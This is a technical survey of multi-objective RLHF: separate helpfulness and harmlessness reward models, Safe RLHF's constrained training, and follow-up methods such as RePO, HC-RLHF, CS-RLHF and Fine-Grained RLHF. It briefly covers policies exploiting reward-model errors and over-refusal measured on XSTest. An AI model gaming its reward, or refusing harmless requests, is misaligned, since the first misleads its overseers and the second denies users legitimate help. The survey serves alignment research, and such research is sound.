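# Multi-objective RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and other attributes

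## Why helpfulness and harmlessness are scored separately

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people judge to be good. It usually combines those judgments into one score for overall quality and trains the model to raise it. Multi-objective RLHF keeps several scores instead. The most common pair is helpfulness (how well an answer does what the user asked) and harmlessness (how well it avoids causing or assisting harm), though researchers have also scored truthfulness, relevance and completeness. The developers must then decide explicitly how much each score counts.

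Much of this research uses HH-RLHF, a dataset introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, collected the data in two separate parts. For the helpfulness data, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

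### How ordinary RLHF works

Training begins with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. This starting model writes two or more answers to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better of two. The prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair.

Developers then train a reward model, a language model whose output is a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

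$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, which pushes winners' scores above losers'. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. An ordinary reward model therefore has no natural zero and no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

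In the last stage the reward model stands in for the human judges. The language model in training, now called the policy and written $\pi$, produces answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the ones with high scores. The RLHF papers of 2023 mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes these shifts in small steps. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

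where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The strength $\beta$ sets the price of moving. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start incurs a charge of $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

Without such a penalty, the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Bai and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and tracked the scores from the other. The two sets of scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average.

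Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's locked phone. The model might refuse, give the full procedure, or describe the kinds of tools without the steps. The scores below are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

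| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: refusal | 0 | 1 |
| B: full answer | 1 | 0 |
| C: limited answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. None of these three answers dominates another, because A scores highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness, B does the reverse, and C falls between them on both. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, so if the outcomes are single answers, all three are on it.

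A policy, however, is a probability distribution over answers, and training raises its average scores. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both scores. Any mix with between 40% and 60% of B also dominates C, so C is not on the front of average scores. That is not necessarily a reason to avoid C, because the even mix gives the full procedure to about half the people who ask.

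One overall score would hide most of this. An even average of the two columns gives both A and B 0.5, which doesn't distinguish a refusal from a complete set of instructions. The empirical argument for separate scores has three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven: that the goals conflict, that people judge one attribute more consistently than overall quality, and that a single reward model trained on both goals loses information.

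### Conflict between the goals

Bai and colleagues found that the two goals conflict in the reward models themselves. A model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing about the other goal would score at chance, so a score well below that means the features rewarded for one goal tend to mark the losing answer for the other. Policies they trained for helpfulness alone were also far easier to prompt into harmful behavior.

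In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) later examined how much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the goals and how much from the training data. They call a preference pair consistent if the winner scores higher than the loser on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, 60% of pairs are inconsistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. To test whether such pairs cause the conflict, they took a model they had trained for harmlessness and trained it further for helpfulness with DPO, using different parts of another dataset, UltraFeedback.

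| Further training for helpfulness | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

The win rate is measured against the starting model. Training on consistent pairs did not reduce harmlessness, but it produced only about a fifth of the helpfulness gain from the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be the reason.

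Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (May 2026), argue that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness starts with the prompts, many of which leave room for only one kind of reward. A dangerous request, for example, lets the model be safe but leaves little room to be useful. They had a model write 16, 32 and then 64 answers to each prompt in a pure safety set. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness grade, and sampling more answers did not raise the ceiling on helpfulness. Training on pairs selected from these samples, together with helpfulness data, gave harmless rates above 99%, but the helpfulness win rate stayed at 53% to 54%.

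One remedy, called MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompts. A language model combines a one-sided safety prompt with a second query that has a different purpose, so a good answer must be both safe and useful. The method then takes the most helpful safe answer to each rewritten prompt as the winner and the least helpful unsafe answer as the loser. When trained on both goals together, MORA reached a 96.54% harmless rate and a 79.13% helpfulness win rate. The best competing method, which selects among sampled answers without rewriting the prompts, reached 94.03% and 70.06%.

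These large gains are evidence against the idea that making a model safer must make it equally less useful, but they don't show that the two goals no longer conflict on a single prompt. Both papers measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model could score perfectly on both by refusing every AdvBench request and answering every AlpacaEval one, so the scores don't measure how it handles prompts where the goals conflict. Better data seems to fix spillover, in which training on dangerous prompts makes a model evasive on ordinary ones, or training on ordinary prompts makes it compliant on dangerous ones. The request from the user with someone else's phone still requires a choice between A, B and C. The sampling experiment is also weaker evidence than Huang and colleagues suggest, because 64 answers from one model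 show what that model tends to write, and the prompt may allow a wider range of answers.

Neither result supports returning to a single score. Xu and colleagues need separate rewards for each objective to tell which pairs are consistent, and MORA needs them to pick winners and losers. Even if most of the measured conflict comes from the data, one finds it by scoring the objectives separately.

### Agreement among annotators

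Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, which makes it hard for annotators to label replies consistently with a single overall preference. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which trains for helpfulness under a limit on harm, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized. To choose the better reply overall, an annotator must first decide how much weight to give safety, so two annotators who see the same facts can still choose differently.

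In one scheme, annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it as safe or unsafe. They then rank pairs of answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. To test whether separate labels helped, the team had answers from the first round of the project relabelled with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on the merged label. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work, and approved at least 90% of what they checked when the labels were separate but less than 80% when they were merged.

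That is a gain of five to seven percentage points, and it may not be stable. *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset paper whose annotation method Dai and colleagues followed, also had annotators judge the two attributes separately. It reports agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness across its larger release, about the same as for the merged label in *Safe RLHF*. The two projects used different answers and different workers, so the comparison is loose, but agreement varied between them by as much as the gain from separate scoring. None of these figures is high, since two people picking at random from a pair would agree half the time.

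Agreement in BeaverTails was much higher, at 81.68%, on whether an answer was safe. Asking a concrete yes-or-no question may therefore improve consistency more than separating the attributes does. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, offer a similar explanation for their own data. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, rewards a model separately for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and their annotators marked specific errors in answers to factual questions. Two workers labelled each of 300 examples, and they agreed about relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, about factual errors for 92% of sentences and about completeness for 85% of answers. The last figure somewhat overstates their consistency, because workers marked 75% of answers as incomplete, and two people who did so at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

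Annotators can disagree even when they label only safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measured disagreement among language models acting as annotators on BeaverTails examples. The hard cases included replies that declined to give an answer and then showed the user how to search for it. In such cases, helpfulness affects the safety judgment regardless of the instructions.

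If single attributes are easier to judge, they should also be easier for reward models to predict. Wu and colleagues report that their completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while a model of overall preference did so in 57.2%. They read this as support for the view that overall judgments are more ambiguous. The gap may support that view, but it could also come from how the labels were made. The overall preferences came directly from people comparing answers. The completeness pairs came from an automatic procedure, which matched each sampled answer to sentences in the source passages and compared those with the sentences behind a human-corrected answer. Such a rule produces more regular labels than a person does, and regular labels are easier to learn. The gap does not come from a shortage of data for the overall-preference model, which had 14,981 training pairs, compared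 with 6,821 for the completeness model.

### What a shared reward model loses

One could collect separate labels and still train a single reward model on all of them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested how much this hurts performance. They used the HH-RLHF data to train helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed versions of six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2. They trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. They evaluated these on 25 benchmark tasks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, in which the right response should get the highest score.

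Their main measure is retention. It takes all the items that at least one of the two specialist models got right and gives the share that the mixed model also got right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Here $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tasks, but varied widely between tests. It was 0.9578 on the hard version of AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, 0.8723 on refusing offensive requests, and about 0.24 on tests with superficially attractive wrong answers. When the mixed models picked the right answer, their scores were also closer to zero than those of the specialized models, which leaves a weaker signal for training a policy.

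Tanwar and Atanasova also identified, for each specialist, the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. About 50% of the combined set was common to both specialists, compared with 30% for random draws with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons in only one specialist's set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

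To test whether the shared neurons carry common or competing information, the researchers copied their activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both sets of activations moved performance in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which is good evidence of competition within the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was close to zero, at −0.039, compared with 0.088 for random neurons.

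Retention is a harsh standard, though, because it compares one model with the pooled successes of two. If the specialists lean in opposite directions, one of them will be right on almost any item, whether or not it can tell the cases apart. The results on XSTest, which mixes requests that deserve refusal with harmless ones that contain alarming words, suggest that this happened:

| Reward model | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when answering is right |
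| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpful-only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Mixed | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The harmless-only models scored the refusal higher almost regardless of the request, and the helpful-only models did nearly the reverse. Averaging the two columns gives about 52% for the harmless-only models, 51% for the helpful-only and 75% for the mixed. On this test, only the mixed models had learned when to refuse.

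Model size also matters. On held-out HH-RLHF data, the mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters) was about 6 points less accurate than the average of its two specialists. For the largest (1.7 billion), the gap was 1 point. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, but the SmolLM2 result fits what Bai and colleagues found with models of up to 52 billion parameters. As their reward models grew, accuracy on both kinds of comparison rose together, and the exact mix of helpful and harmless training data mattered much less. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, reports that training one model on both goals did not reduce accuracy in predicting harmlessness.

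The loss of information seems real in small reward models but may largely disappear in large ones. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so we don't know how much of the loss would carry over to a finished assistant. The phone example gives a better reason to keep two scores at large scale. A single reward model, however accurate, fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness when it is trained, and developers who want a different trade-off cannot recover the two quantities from its output.

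Separate scores leave that rate open, so developers have to settle it before training starts. The XSTest figures show that this choice matters. For a dangerous request and an innocent one alike, the harmless-only model can favor refusal while the helpful-only model favors an answer. The outcome then depends on the size of each score gap and on the rule for weighing one against the other. Developers can add the scores with fixed weights, maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, or train for a range of trade-offs and pick one later. For the user with the locked phone, these rules can lead to different policies even with the same scores for A, B and C.

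## Safe RLHF and the limit on harm

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than to say how much helpfulness one unit of harmlessness is worth. Safe RLHF, developed by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, therefore trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harm under a limit. Setting a limit requires a scale with a fixed zero, which ordinary reward models lack, so the method starts with a different kind of model for harm.

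### A cost model with a fixed zero

Safe RLHF uses annotators' separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with their safety label for each answer. The label is based on 14 harm categories, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. Both answers in a pair can have the same label.

The helpfulness ranking trains an ordinary reward model $R$ with the Bradley-Terry loss.

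The harmlessness ranking and the labels train a cost model $C$, whose output rises with harm. Write $y_+$ for the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_-$ for the less harmful one, and let the label $s$ be $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_+)-C(x,y_-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_+C(x,y_+))+\log\sigma(s_-C(x,y_-))\big]$$

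The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss again, and it depends only on the difference between two costs. The classification terms in the second part use each cost by itself, which fixes the zero point. For example, a safe answer with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the ranking part unchanged, but this answer's cost would be 8 and it would add 8.0 to the loss. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

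The classification terms can also be read as Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the safety boundary and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y)-0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. An unsafe label counts as a judgment that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe label as a judgment that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the labels already give the result of every comparison with it.

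The accuracy of the boundary depends on the trained cost model. In the first round, the model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, after the researchers had added prompts designed to trick the policy, accuracy was about 85%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same university, gives some support for placing the boundary at zero. The researchers had people grade the safety of answers and compared the grades with cost scores. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the graders' scale divided unsafe from safe.

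The ranking part of the cost model's training also matters. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier's output, the policy's harmlessness improved much less.

### From every answer to the average

The goal, as first stated, is strict:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y)\le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt and every answer}$$

Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee something about every answer a language model might produce. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost instead:

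$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The number $d$ sets a safety margin by requiring the average cost to be at most $-d$. Safe RLHF set this limit to 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

To solve this problem they use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ that turns the constraint into part of the objective:

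$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda J_C\big]$$

If the policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ can make the penalty arbitrarily large. If the policy stays under the limit, the inner maximum is at $\lambda = 0$, so only helpfulness counts.

Training alternates between two updates. The first is a PPO step on the policy, which raises

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

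less the KL penalty. With $\lambda=1$, reward and cost have equal weight. With $\lambda=4$, cost has 80% of it. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the steps from growing with the penalty. The researchers split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost, so after the division its strength stays at $\beta/2$ whatever the value of $\lambda$.

The second update changes the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C$$

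Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent costs is used to estimate $J_C$. In the third round, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.04. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, the first update multiplies $\lambda$ by $e^{0.2}$, a rise of 22%. If it is 5 below, $\lambda$ falls by 18%. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. Because $\lambda$ also appears on the right-hand side, a small penalty recovers slowly. At $\lambda=0.1$, a cost 5 above the limit raises it by only 2%.

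### Results over three rounds

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. In each round they sampled answers from the current model, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the model and added the successful attack prompts to the training set.

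Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. The team also used head-to-head comparisons to calculate Elo ratings. Based on human judgments, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

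These are large improvements on both goals, but the policy, the prompts and the threshold all changed between rounds. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so part of the test resembled the new training data. A policy trained on the same prompts without a constraint might also have become much safer, but the team did not run one through all three rounds.

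Whether some of the fixes are improvements also depends on what one counts as harm. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed several, while the third-round model refused. The paper presents the refusal as an improvement, though a student preparing for a debate might disagree.

### What the constraint contributes

Two ablations, which change parts of the method and keep the rest, come closer to an answer. In one, Dai and colleagues used ordinary PPO to train a policy on the merged labels from their test of annotator agreement. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This result supports Safe RLHF as a whole, but it can't show how much the constraint contributed, because the labels, the number of models and the training objective all changed together.

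The other ablation kept the reward and cost models but replaced the adaptive penalty with a fixed one. The policy maximized $R-\nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still beat them.

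This is the best evidence for the adaptive multiplier, though the theory suggests a limit to what it can add. At any moment Safe RLHF trains the policy on $R-\lambda C$. If $\lambda$ settles at some value, a run with the weight fixed at that value from the start should reach roughly the same policy. Safe RLHF may have done better because its $\lambda$ settled at a value the fixed-weight runs didn't try, because a changing penalty helps PPO during training, or because of noise in GPT-4's judgments. The practical benefit is clearer, since one run finds a workable weight that would otherwise take a search. Developers still have to choose the threshold, but it is easier to interpret than a weight because its scale has a meaningful zero.

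Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison between merged and separate labels on the original Alpaca and its Llama 2 and Llama 3 versions. They collected both kinds of label for the same answers, then used ordinary RLHF with the merged labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. They also ran Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, the older dataset with separate labels. The table gives each trained model's win rates against its starting model, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

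| Starting model | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails | RLHF, new merged labels | Safe RLHF, new separate labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Llama 2 version | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Llama 3 version | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

With the new data, Safe RLHF won all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Better data made a bigger difference. On the Llama 2 version, switching Safe RLHF from BeaverTails to the new dataset raised the harmlessness win rate by 30 points. Ordinary RLHF on the new merged labels also beat Safe RLHF on BeaverTails in every comparison. The replication team overlaps with the original one, and the paper does not report whether people or a model judged the answers. Even so, the results suggest that much of the original drop in harmful answers could have come from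 the prompts and labels, and less from the separate scores and the constraint.

### What an average limit allows

The locked-phone example shows what the step from every answer to the average gives away. Let the cost of an answer be 0.4 minus its harmlessness score. The refusal (A) then costs −0.6, the full procedure (B) costs 0.4, and the limited answer (C) costs exactly 0. If the policy gives B with probability $p$ and A the rest of the time, its average cost is

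$$0.4p - 0.6(1-p) = p - 0.6$$

A limit of zero on average harm therefore allows B up to 60% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.6, and no mix that includes C does better. If the limit applied to every answer, B would be ruled out and the model would choose C, with a helpfulness of 0.4. Helpfulness is 0.2 higher under the average limit because the model gives the full procedure to 60% of the people who ask.

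Tightening the threshold doesn't make the policy choose C. At −0.3 the policy can still give B 30% of the time, and at −0.6 it can only refuse. In the Lagrangian, leaving aside the KL penalty, A scores $0.6\lambda$, B scores $1-0.4\lambda$ and C scores 0.4. B scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and A when it is above 1, so no value of $\lambda$ makes C the best answer.

In real training, the averaging also runs across prompts, so very safe answers to some users can offset harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. It gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average, −2.5, satisfies the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

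They also found the effect in practice. They picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average harm, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

### Penalizing each unsafe answer

The remedy from Peng and colleagues, called RePO, counts only the part of a cost that lies above zero. The policy maximizes

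$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),0)\big]$$

less the usual KL penalty. A very safe answer earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. In the phone example, A and C now carry no penalty and B scores $1-0.4\lambda$, so C wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. The weight starts low and rises for as long as the policy produces unsafe answers. It never falls.

The paper proves that this problem is equivalent to the original limit on every answer, provided $\lambda$ can grow without bound. In the experiments, the team capped $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B to keep training under control. With a cap, a harmful answer's reward can still be high enough to outweigh its penalty. The guarantee also covers only harm that the cost model detects.

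| Model and training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, none | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, none | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
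| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, answers with low costs compensate for those with high costs. Average costs are far below zero, yet 9% of the Alpaca answers and 23% of the Llama answers have costs above zero. RePO more than halved both shares without lowering the reward. The first three columns of results come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so GPT-4o's verdicts on other sets of prompts, most of them harmful requests, are a more independent test. Its verdicts give the same ranking, but GPT-4o still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF baseline was the publicly released first-round model, which was trained without red-teaming data.

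### Confidence in the average

Even a developer who is content with an average limit has to estimate that average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train the policy on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then test the trained policy on the reserved prompts and compute an upper bound on its true average:

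$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m$ test costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model. The chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most $\delta$, as long as the sample is large enough for the t-test and users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. The second assumption is strong for a public chatbot, since people change their prompts to get around its defenses.

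The guarantee applies to the average cost, not to single answers. A policy that gives B to 55% of the people who make the locked-phone request has an average cost of −0.05. With $\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 test answers, it would pass about 97% of the time.

Chittepu and colleagues leave out the classification terms and train their cost model on rankings alone, so a cost of zero need not match the annotators' line between safe and unsafe. Their method certifies that the average cost is below a threshold, but the threshold has no fixed meaning without the safety labels.

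In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. With Llama 3.2-3B and one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's on helpfulness by 55 to 30 and on harmlessness by 46 to 29, with the rest tied.

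### Fixed penalties and steadier updates

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\ 0\big)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed throughout and $d$ now standing for the limit itself. This looks much like RePO, but it averages the costs first and cuts off the negative part afterwards. In the phone example, any $\lambda$ above 1 leads to the same policy as Safe RLHF, with B 60% of the time. The paper's theorem bounds the excess over the limit: if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\varepsilon$ of $d$. The result applies to an optimal policy, which PPO may not find, and in practice the team chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial. They state that the method enforces safety only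 in expectation.

Their cost model also differs. It is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and its costs run from 0 to 1. Safe answers can therefore compensate less for harmful ones, because no answer can have a negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.1, no more than a fifth of answers can score above 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings distort Safe RLHF's cost model. With $k$ answers to a prompt, there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the rankings could give a safe answer a cost above zero, marking it as harmful, because other answers are safer. That count assumes each label enters the loss once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each pair contributes two classification terms and one ranking term, so the number of classification terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

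Their measurements are harder to dismiss. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse when they should, their cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on answers from two policies, while Safe RLHF's scored 0.07 and 0.32. In another test, Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers written by its own policy, though human experts judged at least 714 safe. Peng and colleagues had found that a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.58% of such answers. The prompts differed, but the gap is so wide that the two teams may also have applied the model differently.

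People compared the finished policies on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to get around safety training. They preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 602 to 503 on helpfulness and by 677 to 455 on harmlessness. Since the cost model, its data and the penalty all changed, the result doesn't show that a fixed penalty is better than an adaptive one.

The adaptive multiplier can make training oscillate, as in the phone example. When $\lambda$ is below 1, training moves the policy toward B until the average cost rises above the limit and $\lambda$ goes up. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, training moves the policy toward A, the cost falls, and $\lambda$ comes down again. Without a KL penalty to damp the swings, the policy and $\lambda$ can keep circling around 60% B and $\lambda=1$, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

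Optimistic updates, a standard technique for problems with two opposing objectives, reduce this oscillation. Each step replaces the current gradient $g_k$ with $2g_k - g_{k-1}$, which extrapolates from the last change to anticipate the next opposing update. In simple problems of this form, the latest policy then converges, whereas ordinary updates may satisfy the limit only on average over the whole run. The policy still converges to the 60% mix, because the constraint has not changed.

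## Fine-Grained RLHF and other ways to combine scores

Safe RLHF scores each answer once, when it is complete, and adjusts the weight on harm during training. Fine-Grained RLHF, by Wu and colleagues, keeps its weights fixed. It uses a separate reward model for each type of error and scores the answer piece by piece instead of only at the end.

### One answer, three reward models

In the main test, T5-large, a small language model by current standards, answered ambiguous factual questions in a few sentences, given passages that contained the facts. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 example answers. Workers then marked the errors in its answers to other questions, and the team trained three reward models on those marks.

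| Reward model | Unit it scores | Output | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Part of a sentence, up to a comma or semicolon | −1 for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, otherwise +1 | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Sentence | −1 for facts that are wrong or missing from the passages, otherwise +1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | A number, higher when less information is missing | 0.3 |

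Ordinary RLHF attaches its one reward to the last token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word). Fine-Grained RLHF gives each token $a_t$ the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $w_k$ is the weight of reward model $k$, and $T_j^k$ is the position where the $j$-th unit for that model ends. Most tokens end no unit and incur only the KL penalty. A comma can bring 0.3 or −0.3 for relevance, and the end of a sentence brings a factuality reward as well. The completeness reward comes with the last token. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards as usual.

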